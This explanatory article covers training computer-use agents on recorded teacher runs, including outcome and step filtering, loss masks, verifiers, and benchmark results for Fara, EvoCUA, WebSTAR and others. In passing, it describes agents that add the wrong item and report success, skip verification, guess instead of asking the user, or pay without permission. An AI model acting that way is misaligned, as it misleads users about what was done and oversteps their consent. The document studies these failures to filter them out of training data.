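# Training computer-use models on recorded agent runs: which runs to keep, what filtering changes, and what failures teach

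## How recorded agent runs become training data

A computer-use model is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at a picture of the screen and responding with a mouse click, a keystroke or a scroll. Developers build these models for chores such as filling in forms, comparing prices and editing spreadsheets in programs that have no special interface for machines. Most start from a general model that can already read images and text. To train it to finish a task of twenty clicks, developers need examples of finished tasks, and the internet has very few because almost nobody publishes a record of what they clicked and why.

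Many developers therefore generate the records with an existing agent. They have it attempt thousands of tasks, save everything it sees and does, and train a new model to imitate it. The record of one attempt is called a *trajectory*, or *run*. The agent that produces the runs is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on them is the *student*. Sometimes the teacher is an earlier version of the student. Some runs succeed, many fail, and most mix sensible steps with useless ones. Developers disagree about which runs and steps a student should learn from.

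### One step and one run

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Fara1.5 models work in a cycle of observing, thinking and acting. The model receives the current screenshot and the page's address, writes a short thought, and issues one action. The browser carries out the action, the screen changes, and the cycle repeats. Besides clicking, typing and scrolling, the model can store a fact for later, ask the user a question, or end the run with an answer.

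Suppose a user asks for the cheapest two-person tent in an online shop, placed in the basket. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | Screen | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | The search box is at the top. | Click the search box |
| 2 | Search box with cursor | I should search for the product. | Type "two-person tent", press Enter |
| 3 | 48 results, most popular first | I need the cheapest. | Click "Price: low to high" |
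| 4 | The same results, re-sorted | The top item is a groundsheet. The next one is a tent for two. | Click the second item |
| 5 | Product page | This is the right tent. | Click "Add to basket" |
| 6 | Basket with one tent | Paying would need the user's permission. | End the run, report name and price |

The run ends at the basket because a purchase is a *critical point*, a step where the agent should stop and ask the user before going ahead.

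In symbols, let $q$ be the instruction, $o_t$ the screen at step $t$, $r_t$ the thought and $a_t$ the action. A run of $T$ steps is then

$$\tau = (q,\; o_1, r_1, a_1,\; o_2, r_2, a_2,\; \dots,\; o_T, r_T, a_T).$$

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this definition for Microsoft's first model in the series. The model learns to predict the next thought and action from the instruction, the current screen and everything that came before. One screenshot can take up thousands of tokens (the fragments of text or image that a model processes), so the input keeps only the three most recent screens, along with the earlier thoughts and actions as text.

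### The collection pipeline

Collecting runs starts with generating tasks for the agent to attempt. For Fara-7B, about 67% of the training tasks came from an agent that explored randomly chosen websites and refined each task as it learned what the site allowed. For another 28%, the developers picked web addresses by category, such as shops, restaurants and airlines, and had a language model turn them into specific requests. The rest were variations on existing tasks. Exploration tends to yield easy tasks. Successful runs on them took five or six actions on average, compared with 21 for flight searches and about 51 for shopping lists of three to seven items.

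Models that generate tasks also generate some impossible ones. Awadallah and colleagues found that up to 29% of Fara-7B's proposed tasks were unachievable or uncheckable unless they required each task to meet four conditions: it needed no login, was fully specified, had a plausible use, and had an outcome that a program could verify.

*ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal check, built at Nvidia for desktop tasks. Along with each goal, the model writes a few yes-or-no preconditions, such as whether a certain spreadsheet exists on the desktop. A second prompt to the same model answers each one from the screenshot and the machine's set-up file. If any answer is "no", the model receives the answers and tries again to write a goal. The check is meant partly to avoid wasted computing. Jung and colleagues also argue that impossible tasks teach a student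 to invent files that do not exist. They applied the check to only part of their data.

Next the teacher attempts the task. Fara-7B's teacher was a pair of agents, one planning and one operating the browser. For Fara1.5, Microsoft replaced the pair with a single agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which raised the teacher's success rate on one set of web tasks from 67% to 83%. But a stronger teacher is not necessarily a better one to copy. Awadallah and colleagues barred the GPT-5.4 agent from composing elaborate web addresses that jump straight to a results page, because a small student cannot do the same and would learn nothing from it about using the site.

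Most attempts fail. On Fara-7B's main pool of explored websites, 54% of attempts stopped with an error, and the judges accepted 43% as successful. For flights, the accepted share was only 3%, which rose to 11% after the developers moved to a commercial browser-hosting service.

A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether a run achieved its task, or scores how well the agent carried it out. Microsoft used three language-model judges for Fara-7B, and for Fara1.5 it added checks on efficiency and on behaviour at critical points. Some Fara1.5 runs took place in *synthetic environments*, sandboxed copies of websites whose internal state the developers can inspect and reset, so a verifier can compare the database before and after the run. Jung and colleagues used the teacher's own declaration of success or failure at the end of each run as a rough label, with no outside judge. Datasets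 can therefore differ considerably in what they count as a successful run.

### From runs to training examples

A run of $T$ steps becomes $T$ training examples. The tent run yields six. In the third, the input consists of the instruction, the first two steps and the list of 48 results, and the target output is the thought about price together with the click on the sorting menu. Writing $h_t$ for the history before step $t$, the set of examples from one run is

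$$\mathcal{D}(\tau) = \{\,(q, h_t, o_t) \rightarrow (r_t, a_t)\,\}_{t=1}^{T}.$$

Jung and colleagues turned 93,000 runs into 3.1 million examples in this way. They formatted each history as the student model will receive it in use, with up to three recent screenshots and older steps condensed into text. Fara-7B's 145,603 runs contain about a million steps, or an average of 6.9 per run. Each step is one example, so a 51-step shopping-list run that passes the judges counts about as much in training as seven average runs.

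The training itself is *supervised fine-tuning*: the developers adjust the model until it reproduces the recorded thoughts and actions. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *TongUI*, sum the loss over the steps of each run. With one addition, the weight $m_t$, the formula is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\left[\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid q, h_t, o_t)\right].$$

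Here $\theta$ is the student's adjustable parameters, $D$ is the collection of runs, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's exact thought and action. A step adds a penalty of about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty. Click coordinates are also text, so the loss does not measure distance on the screen.

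The weight $m_t$ is 1 for a step the student should learn and 0 for a step that serves only as context. Together, these weights form a *loss mask*. In Fara1.5's examples, the mask is 1 only for the last three steps, whose screenshots are still in the input, so the student is never trained to reproduce a click on a screen it cannot see.

The formula has no term for success. A pointless click in a successful run gets the same reinforcement as the decisive one, and five perfect steps in a failed run get none if the developers discarded the run. In plain supervised fine-tuning, developers can account for quality only by choosing which runs to include in $D$ and how to weight their steps.

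### Why imitation is fragile

The student trains on histories produced by the teacher, but when it is used, it has to act on histories it produced itself. Suppose the student in the tent shop clicks slightly too low on the sorted list and opens the page of a tent-pole repair kit. If the teacher always clicked correctly, no run in the data contains this page. The student has learned to click "Add to basket" on product pages, so it may well add the repair kit, find one item in the basket and report success. The repair-kit page is an *off-trajectory state*, a screen that the student reaches through its own mistakes and that never appears in the successful runs.

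If the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ on each familiar screen and never recovers, it completes $T$ steps without error with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. At a 2% error rate, that is 87% for a run of seven steps and 36% for a run of fifty. Because an early error also spoils every step after it, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$ when $\epsilon T$ is small, so a task twice as long has about four times as many. A student that could correct each error at once would spoil only about $\epsilon T$ steps. The no-recovery assumption is pessimistic, since most mistakes in real software can be undone with a Back button, but the student has to have learned when to press it.

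Experiments with OpenCUA, an open family of computer-use models from the University of Hong Kong and the company Moonshot AI, are consistent with compounding error. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of their smaller models repeatedly with random variation in its output switched off, from starting points that differed only in small details such as the system date. The model solved 20.1% of the tasks in a desktop test in a single attempt, and 38.6% in at least one of sixteen attempts. CAPTCHAs and slow networks explain some of that gap, so it does not cleanly measure compounding error.

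Doubling the step limit from 50 to 100 also helped little, raising the score of Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model only from 34.1% to 34.8%. Most of the tasks need fewer than 50 steps, but they also saw models fail to detect their own mistakes and use the extra steps to repeat themselves.

### Why developers record agents, and where people still come in

Human demonstrations are slow to collect because a single task can take dozens of steps, most of which need an explanation as well as a click. An agent records its reasoning as it works. Awadallah and colleagues estimated the cost of Microsoft's first pipeline, FaraGen, from 600 runs averaging 19 steps. Their estimate was $0.59 per run with OpenAI's o4-mini as teacher and judge, $1.08 with o3, and $1 with GPT-5. At $1 per run, the whole Fara-7B collection would cost roughly $150,000, and probably less, since its average run is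 much shorter than 19 steps. The estimate appears to leave out attempts that broke off midway, so an accepted run on a difficult kind of site must cost more.

Nearly all of the money goes to running the tasks. With GPT-5, the three verifiers together cost about five cents per run, so judging every run is cheap. A strict filter is expensive mainly because it discards runs that cost money to produce.

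People still supply some of the data. The largest public set of human desktop recordings is AgentNet, which Wang and colleagues collected for OpenCUA. It contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps. A recorder runs in the background on the annotator's own computer and captures video and mouse and keyboard input. Software then merges thousands of tiny events into a few meaningful actions. For each click, it picks a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a cursor already on the button would show the model where to click.

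The annotators don't record their thoughts, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes them afterwards. It also flags wrong or redundant steps, which training skips. The added thoughts matter a great deal, since a model trained on only the screens and actions solved just 4.4% of the desktop tasks. Jung and colleagues report that their agent runs have a large advantage over human recordings as training data. Human recordings also support the automated pipelines. Microsoft gives them to a coding agent as a pattern for its synthetic websites, and Nvidia's task generator imitates the style of AgentNet's instructions.

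Published tutorials are another source of training data. Zhang and colleagues collected how-to videos and illustrated articles, took the screens from the pictures and the steps from the narration, and had an existing agent fill in the thoughts and actions. About a third of the material passed their filters.

### The tests, and how good the best systems are

The table lists the main tests for screen-based work. The scores of the small models show how far they stand from the strongest systems.

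| Test | Contents | Strong system | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 desktop tasks, each with a checking script | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% | EvoCUA-8B: 46.1%; OpenCUA-7B: 28.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites | Hark: 97.7% (human judges) | Fara1.5-9B: 63.4%; Fara-7B: 34.1% (automatic judge) |
| WebVoyager | Tasks on live websites, with a language model as judge | Fara1.5's teacher: 93.4% | Fara1.5-9B: 86.6%; Fara-7B: 73.5% |
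| WebTailBench v1.5 | 609 web tasks of kinds that other tests neglect | Fara1.5's teacher: 57.4% | Fara1.5-9B: 32.3%; Fara-7B: 24.1% |

AndroidWorld tests agents on 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. Terminal-Bench tests them on tasks they solve by typing commands in a text window, with no screenshots or mouse. It is relevant here because some of the cleanest experiments on filtering used command-line agents.

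The OSWorld figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking as of August. An agent system that could also write code scored even higher, at 90.2%. The website gentic.news puts the human score at 72.4%, which the best systems have passed. Holo3, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, reached 80.4%, so size alone does not explain the small models' lower scores.

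The leading Online-Mind2Web score comes from Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026), also as of August. Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced the test in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) and found that leading agents scored far lower on it than their developers had reported on WebVoyager. Results also depend heavily on who or what judges them, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026), so the 97.7% and the 63.4% in the table are not strictly comparable. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the official ranking, asks developers not to train on the tasks.

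Developers of the strongest models now report scores on OSWorld 2, a harder successor to OSWorld that began with 108 long workflows. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 72.6% for the model of the same name. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 89.3% for its own model on version 2.1 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies used only the tasks that need no internet connection, and both gave partial credit. Scores are much lower without partial credit. In one independent run that Steel.dev lists, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3% with it and 31.4% without. According to *OSWorld2.0*, the paper behind the test, agents lost track of constraints, skipped verification, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They seldom had trouble with basic clicking.

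Most of the public evidence on which runs to keep still comes from small models that perform well below this level, because their developers publish the data and the comparisons, while the makers of the strongest systems mostly do not.

### Four positions

Developers largely agree on how to produce runs. They divide over what to do once the verdicts are in:

- Train only on runs that passed a check, because a student copies whatever it trains on, including the mistakes that sank a failed run.
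- Judge each step by itself, because successful runs contain useless clicks and failed runs contain good ones.
- Keep failed runs in the training set as well, because they cover hard tasks and awkward screens that the successful runs leave out.
- Convert failures into corrections, or into comparisons between a better and a worse action, because a failed run on its own contains no example of what the agent should have done instead.

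## The case for training only on runs that passed a check

Developers who take the strictest view train the student only on runs that a verifier accepts, so that it doesn't copy mistakes such as adding the repair kit to the basket instead of a tent. They have the teacher attempt each task many times and discard the runs that the verifier rejects. Researchers call this procedure *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The rule that keeps or discards whole runs is an *outcome filter*.

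Failed runs also make up a larger share of the training steps than of the runs. Awadallah and colleagues found that the successful runs of their Fara1.5 models were much shorter than the failed ones, which often continued until they hit the 100-step limit. If one run in five failed, and failed runs were four times as long as successful ones, half of the steps the student trains on would come from failures.

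Repeated attempts at each task keep a strict filter from emptying the dataset. If the teacher solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For a task it solves 5% of the time, 32 attempts raise that chance to 81%.

*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) wastes fewer of those attempts by saving snapshots of the virtual machine as the agent works. When a run fails or wanders, a model estimates where the first mistake occurred. The system then restores the last good snapshot before that step, and the agent tries again with a description of the problem. Only the most efficient successful branch enters the training set. On tasks that combine 40 elementary operations across three applications, the agent succeeded in 49.8% of cases, compared with 14.6% when it restarted from the beginning with the same number of retries.

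### The lower-bound argument

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give the position its theoretical support, building on older results. Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise its expected reward. If the reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a run that passes the check and 0 for a run that fails, the expected reward is simply the success rate. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that the student produces run $\tau$, and $\mu(\tau)$ the probability that the source of the data produces it. The student's success rate is then

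$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right].$$

The second form is an average over recorded runs, each weighted by how much more or less likely the student is to produce it than the source was. For any positive number $x$, $x \ge 1+\log x$. Applying this to the weights gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D^+}[\log p_\theta(\tau)] + \text{constant},$$

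where $D^+$ is the set of kept runs, $c$ is the source's own success rate, and the constant does not depend on the student. Apart from terms that the student cannot influence, $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of log-probabilities that supervised fine-tuning already maximises. Imitating the kept runs therefore raises a floor under the success rate.

The floor equals the true success rate only while the student behaves like the source, because $x = 1+\log x$ only at $x=1$. A student that learned to reproduce the source's successes perfectly, in software that responds the same way every time, would always succeed. Its floor would be 99% if the source succeeded 90% of the time, 77% if the source succeeded 40% of the time, and only 14% at 3%. Real students never match the successes perfectly, so the gap between the floor and the true success rate matters. Training can make the recorded runs more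 likely, for instance by teaching the student to copy their phrasing, without making success more likely.

The argument fits a model that trains on its own successes better than one that copies a stronger teacher. Qin and Springenberg assume that training starts from the source's behaviour. If they cannot compute the source's probabilities, they approximate them by first training a model on the full dataset, including failures. A small student that copies GPT-5.4 starts with behaviour far from GPT-5.4's. It may give GPT-5.4's exact runs such low probabilities that the floor is below zero, where the inequality still holds but guarantees nothing.

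The argument also doesn't show that failed runs do harm. They drop out of the formula because their reward is zero. A developer could instead give them a negative reward and train the student away from them, but the student can keep making a failed run less likely without limit, and training it to do so can wreck it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes dropping the failures as a simple way to avoid that. The drawback is that the student stays closer to the source, which limits how much it can improve before the developers have to collect new runs.

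Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to the kept runs that the student has become likely to produce. They limit these weights because extreme values make training erratic. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a similar trade-off for a related method, which has a provably tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning but is unstable on some tasks.

### How Fara1.5 admits a run

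Microsoft's Fara1.5 pipeline is a full example of strict filtering. For live websites, a model explores each site once and summarizes what it offers. Another model turns the summary into tasks, following a partly random specification that sets how many steps each task should need, how the user phrases it, and whether it is possible. One resulting request was "new listings near miami beach with pool maybe condo or house".

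Live sites are unsuitable for tasks that need a login or have lasting effects, so Awadallah and colleagues also built six synthetic environments. These cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. A coding agent wrote each one, including its database, and people reviewed it over three to five rounds.

GPT-5.4 then attempts the tasks while another model plays the user, answering questions and sometimes adding a follow-up request. On live sites, a safety check screens each question the agent asks. If answering it could lead to a real purchase, login or message, the system stops the run and discards it. The verifiers check the remaining runs for correctness, efficiency and consulting the user, and only runs that pass all three checks enter the training set. The last column of the table applies each check to the tent shop.

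| Check | Method | Requirement | Example of a rejected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness on live sites | A model writes a scoring guide for the task and grades the run against it step by step | Score of at least 0.8 out of 1 | The agent chooses the groundsheet |
| Correctness in synthetic environments | Software compares the database before and after, and a model judges the difference; for questions, a model's answer is compared with a stored one | The intended change and no other, or the right answer | The agent adds a second item to the basket |
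| Efficiency | A model looks for loops and unnecessary actions | Rating of at least 4 out of 5 | The agent re-sorts the list three times before choosing the right tent |
| Consulting the user | A model works out where the agent should have stopped to ask | The agent stopped wherever it had to | The agent pays without permission |

The efficiency check rejects even successful runs if they took unnecessary steps. Awadallah and colleagues argue that a student trained on such runs would be correct but slow, and every extra step takes time and costs money.

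The check is also looser in one respect on live sites, because the correctness score rewards sound intermediate steps and can be high even when the final result is wrong. In one test by Awadallah and colleagues, the finished 9-billion-parameter model was asked to find five job listings in Madison, Wisconsin, but one of the five it returned was in Verona. The run scored 0.94 for process, above the 0.8 that the training filter requires, but a separate judgement of the outcome marked it as a failure. Database comparisons are less error-prone, and Awadallah and colleagues prefer a synthetic environment whenever a task can run in one.

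Runs from this pipeline make up about 85% of Fara1.5's training examples. Live websites supply 60% of the total, synthetic environments about 13%, and form-filling and conversations with the user another 12.5%. The rest teaches related skills, such as finding a named button in a screenshot.

The size of the verifiers' contribution is unknown. Awadallah and colleagues compare three model sizes, try different data mixtures, and test the value of synthetic websites against a control, but they don't appear to have published a student model trained on runs the verifiers hadn't checked. Fara1.5 improves on Fara-7B, but it also has a stronger teacher, new environments and a newer base model, so the improvement is not evidence for the filter in particular.

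### EvoCUA and the returns from more rounds

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Chinese company Meituan, applies the same idea to desktop software, with more of the data coming from the model's own attempts. A task generator writes each instruction along with a program that checks the computer's final state, then runs that program in a sandbox and revises it until it works. An existing agent then attempts the tasks. People inspect any task for which the checking program and a separate reward model give very different success rates for the agent.

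Training begins with about 1,000 high-quality runs, which teach the model the available actions and a format for its reasoning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows. The system gives each task a few attempts at first and allows more only if the success rate is too low, so most of the computing goes to tasks that the model solves some of the time. A judge also masks redundant steps in the successful runs, so the method combines an outcome filter with a step filter. Preference training then uses the failures, and the cycle repeats.

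For the 32-billion-parameter model, rejection-sampling fine-tuning added 3.13 points on OSWorld-Verified and the preference stage another 3.21. In a separate experiment on an early version of a 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA model, Xue and colleagues left out both the initial 1,000 runs and the preference stage, and used only successes for three rounds:

| Round | Starting model | Samples | Gain over the baseline |
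|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 20,000 | 2.61 points |
| 2 | Model from round 1 | 226,000 | 6.79 points |
| 3 | Baseline again | 1 million, pooled from all rounds | 8.12 points |

This is good evidence that imitating successes can improve a model substantially. The full method, including preference training and a second cycle, added 10.67 points to an OpenCUA model of the same size, so training on successes alone achieved about three quarters of that gain. The fraction is rough because the two experiments used different amounts of data and possibly different versions of the model.

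The gains also flatten. Each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points between the first and second rounds, and about 0.6 between the second and third. Xue and colleagues attribute this to data volume, noise, and samples that no longer match the model's current behaviour, and they argue that a better model tolerates less noise. They also describe the model's own successes as low in noise but limited in how much the model can learn from them, because it could already produce them. The lower-bound argument supports this. A filter removes almost nothing on a task the model solves 95% of the time, so the kept runs barely differ from what the model already does, and it keeps nothing on a task the model never solves.

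Three data points are too few to separate these explanations. The third round differs from the second in its size, its starting model, and the age of its data. The last gain of 1.33 points is only about five tasks on OSWorld-Verified, and Xue and colleagues note that repeated tests of the same model give different scores.

Yu and colleagues reached a similar plateau with CUA-Master. They fine-tuned on accepted runs in three rounds, ending with about 115,000 tasks, and restarted from the same base model each time. When progress on the easier tests slowed, they switched to reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks, which added roughly 15 points on OSWorld 2 and on another difficult test, Agents' Last Exam. *Agent Q* (2024) had reported that filtered imitation tends to do worse than reinforcement learning. So even developers who train only on successes often think another stage of training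 is needed afterward.

### Tests that vary the filter

EvoCUA's gains are all measured against the model before training. A fairer test of the filter would be to train two copies of a student model in the same way, one on selected runs and one on an equally large unselected sample. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Dockerless* on coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files and never see a screen.

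One study collected 16,000 attempts to fix reported problems in real projects. Checking a fix usually means installing the project and running its tests, which takes a lot of work for each project. The study's verifier reads the code instead. It writes two to four questions about what a correct fix has to do, sends a separate agent to look for evidence on each, and gives the fix a score between 0 and 1. It is also given a known correct fix for comparison, which helps considerably but is seldom available for web tasks.

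Zeng and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on different selections of runs. The table shows the percentage of problems each resulting model solved on three versions of the coding test SWE-bench.

| Training runs | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
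| Best-ranked 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |

Training on all the runs gave no gain on any of the three tests. Although the verifier is far from perfect, training on the quarter it ranked highest beat training on a random quarter by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points, so the gain does not come simply from using a smaller set. It also matched training on 4,000 runs collected in fully installed projects, where the agent could use the project's own tools.

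The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On the Multilingual test, the model trained on a random 4,000 runs beat the one trained on all 16,000 by three points. Selection for quality can't explain that gap, so either the amount of training matters or differences of this size can arise by chance. On the Verified test, the filtered model solved only five more of the 500 problems than the base model.

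The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of keeping only runs that passed, because Zeng and colleagues ranked all the runs together and kept the top quarter. The verifier may score fixes for easy problems highest, so the selected runs may differ from the random ones in their mix of tasks as well as their quality.

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, offer a second comparison, again with agents that write code. Their tasks ask an agent to improve a simple machine-learning program, called the baseline, by editing it and running experiments. GPT-5 served as the teacher and made up to 256 attempts at each of 555 tasks. They compared three ways of choosing the training runs:

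- They kept all the runs.
- They kept runs that scored well relative to other attempts at the same task. For a run with score $s$, they computed $z=(s-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are here the mean and standard deviation of the scores on that task, and discarded runs below a threshold.
- They kept runs that beat the baseline.

Students trained on the runs that beat the baseline did best, those trained on runs chosen by relative score came in the middle, and those trained on all the runs did worst. When every attempt at a task is poor, the relative score still passes the least poor ones, which may explain why it did less well than the baseline rule. A fixed standard, such as beating the baseline, rejects them all, but GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks, so more than a third of the tasks contributed no runs under that rule.

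The result agrees with Dockerless but is weaker evidence, because the three rules presumably left training sets of different sizes. Zeng and colleagues controlled for size with their random sample. The result is also little help in deciding how strict a filter should be. Cai and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the relative score and found that 0.1 worked best. They took this as support for strict selection, but under their formula 0.1 keeps the most runs of the three.

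Both comparisons favour filtering, but both come from agents that work with code. There appears to be no published equivalent for Fara1.5, EvoCUA or CUA-Master, which work with screens. How much filtering helps these agents probably depends on how often the teacher fails. Most attempts on Fara-7B's main pool of websites failed, so without filtering the student would have learned mostly from failures. Fara1.5's stronger teacher leaves far fewer failures to remove, unless the developers give it harder tasks.

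## The case for judging each step instead of the whole run

Suppose the agent in the tent shop opens a repair kit by mistake, returns to the list and then puts the right tent in the basket. An outcome filter accepts the run, and the student learns the wrong click along with the correct ones. Fara1.5's efficiency check may reject such a run, but that would discard the correct clicks too.

Some developers therefore filter steps instead of runs. The training loss is a sum over steps, so they can keep some of a run's steps and drop others. The potential gain from a *step filter* depends on how many bad steps the successful runs contain.

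In *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini scored more than half of the steps in successful runs too low to keep. The runs came from OpenAI's computer-use-preview model, which attempted 1,326 web tasks sixteen times each, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. GPT-4o judged 13,338 of the resulting 21,000 runs successful, and o4-mini then scored their 267,000 steps, about 20 per run, one by one.

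### How the grader scores a step

For each step, o4-mini receives the task, the earlier actions, recent screenshots and an enlarged crop of the spot where the agent is about to click, marked with a red circle. It does not see what the click led to, because He and colleagues ask for the expected value of the action before it runs. The grading has four stages:

1. The model describes the screen and whatever lies under the red circle.
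2. It restates the action in plain words and decides whether the action helps with the task. A click that misses its target can score at most 5.
3. It proposes three other actions and predicts where each would lead. If one of them is clearly better, the score cannot exceed 6.
4. It gives a whole number from 0 to 10. Zero means certain failure or an error that the agent cannot undo, 5 is a borderline step, and 10 is a step that clearly helps and has no better alternative.

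Steps that score above 5 count as good, so a helpful but second-best action can pass with a score of exactly 6. Under the instructions, an action that fixes an earlier problem must also score above 5. Otherwise the grader might mark down a click that leads back to the search results, since a perfect agent would never have needed it.

### Masking a step without deleting it

He and colleagues don't cut the bad steps out of the runs. They set the loss mask from the score $s_t$ of each step:

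$$m_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t > 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The history $h_t$ still contains every earlier step, good or bad. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) had already used this kind of mask for agents that work with text.

Here is an invented run in the tent shop, with invented scores:

| Step | Screen | Action | Score | Mask |
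|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 results, most popular first | Click "Price: low to high" | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | Results sorted by price | Click slightly too low, on a repair kit | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Repair-kit page | Click "Back to results" | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | Results sorted by price | Click the tent | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | Tent page | Click "Add to basket" | 10 | 1 |

If $p_t$ is the student's probability for the recorded thought and action at step $t$, the loss is $-(\log p_1+\log p_3+\log p_4+\log p_5)$. The loss omits $p_2$, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the student for making the misclick at step 2 more likely.

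Step 3 makes sense only because step 2 happened. If the developers deleted step 2, the run would show the agent on a repair-kit page without showing how it got there. Masking step 2 keeps the wrong click in the student's history, so the student also learns to recover from the mistake by leaving the page.

OpenAI's model doesn't reveal its reasoning, so o4-mini writes a thought for every action afterwards, with instructions to justify the action even if it is wrong. The history the student reads at step 3 may therefore include a confident argument for the mistaken click on the repair kit.

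### What the filter gained

He and colleagues first trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on successful runs. One learned all 97,000 steps, and the other only the 46,000 that passed the grader. On ten of WebVoyager's websites, the unfiltered copy solved 29.9% of the tasks and the filtered copy 39.6%. The filtered copy did better on every site, with leads ranging from 2 points on Hugging Face to 19 on BBC News. It also led when both copies trained on about 25,000 steps, so the smaller size of its training set doesn't explain its advantage.

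In a later comparison with four attempts at each task, the averages were 32.6% and 43.4%, with margins of error under four points, so the gap is too large to be chance. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a rival open model, scored 30.0% in the same table. He and colleagues claim that their student model leads it by more than 15 points. That matches a separate score of 47.0% for the student, but the lead is 13 points on the four-attempt average.

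The small model's results on two other live-website tests are less clear. Filtering raised its score from 14.8% to 17.2% on Mind2Web-Live and from 12.3% to 17.0% on Online-Mind2Web, but the margins of error are as large as the gains. A 32-billion-parameter student gained more, from 14.5% to 20.4% on Mind2Web-Live and from 14.5% to 23.8% on Online-Mind2Web.

The most informative experiment varied the cut-off. Each student trained on 100,000 steps, so the amount of data stayed the same:

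| Steps kept | WebVoyager, one attempt | WebVoyager, at least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| Score above 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| Score above 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| Score above 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| Score above 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

Most of the gain comes from removing steps that scored 3 or 4. The remaining differences are about three points at most, which is within the margin of error. The experiment supports removing steps that the grader considers clearly wrong, but it gives little reason to demand the best possible action. With a stricter cut-off, developers also have to record more runs to collect the same number of steps.

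### A small model to replace the grader

Scoring every step costs more than scoring every run, since a single run can have up to 100 steps. He and colleagues therefore collected 200,000 steps graded by o4-mini, half of them with scores above 5, in a dataset called WebSCORE. They used it to train StepRM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict the scores. They then trained separate students on a new pool of 200,000 steps, on the steps in it that o4-mini passed, and on those that StepRM passed.

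| Student | Test | All steps | Passed by o4-mini | Passed by StepRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | WebVoyager | 27.0% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| 7B | Mind2Web-Live | 6.3% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| 7B | Online-Mind2Web | 9.5% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| 32B | WebVoyager | 33.4% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| 32B | Mind2Web-Live | 8.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 32B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.1% | 16.5% | 15.3% |

He et al. describe StepRM as equal to o4-mini. Their results support this for the larger student model, but the smaller one scored three to five points lower with StepRM than with o4-mini on every test. The table also reports a second trial of step filtering, on new data, in which students trained on filtered steps beat those trained on unfiltered ones in all twelve comparisons.

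### Redundant steps and endless clicking

EvoCUA's step filter targets redundant actions rather than errors. Xue and colleagues report that when the filtering is too weak, the model gives conflicting actions for the same screen and clicks the same coordinates endlessly.

Imitation can explain both. If the runs contain two different actions for one screen, the student divides its probability between them. If the recorded agent clicked an unresponsive button three times, two of the resulting examples have a click on that button as the latest action in the history and the same click as the target, so the student learns to follow a click with an identical one. EvoCUA trains in rounds on its own output, so a habit from one round can enter the data for the next. Xue and colleagues call effective filtering a prerequisite for several rounds of training, but they give no separate score for it. The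 gain of about three points from rejection-sampling fine-tuning includes the effects of both the outcome filter and the mask.

They cut more from runs on impossible tasks, removing every intermediate action and keeping only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure. Presumably this keeps the model from learning to take aimless actions before giving up.

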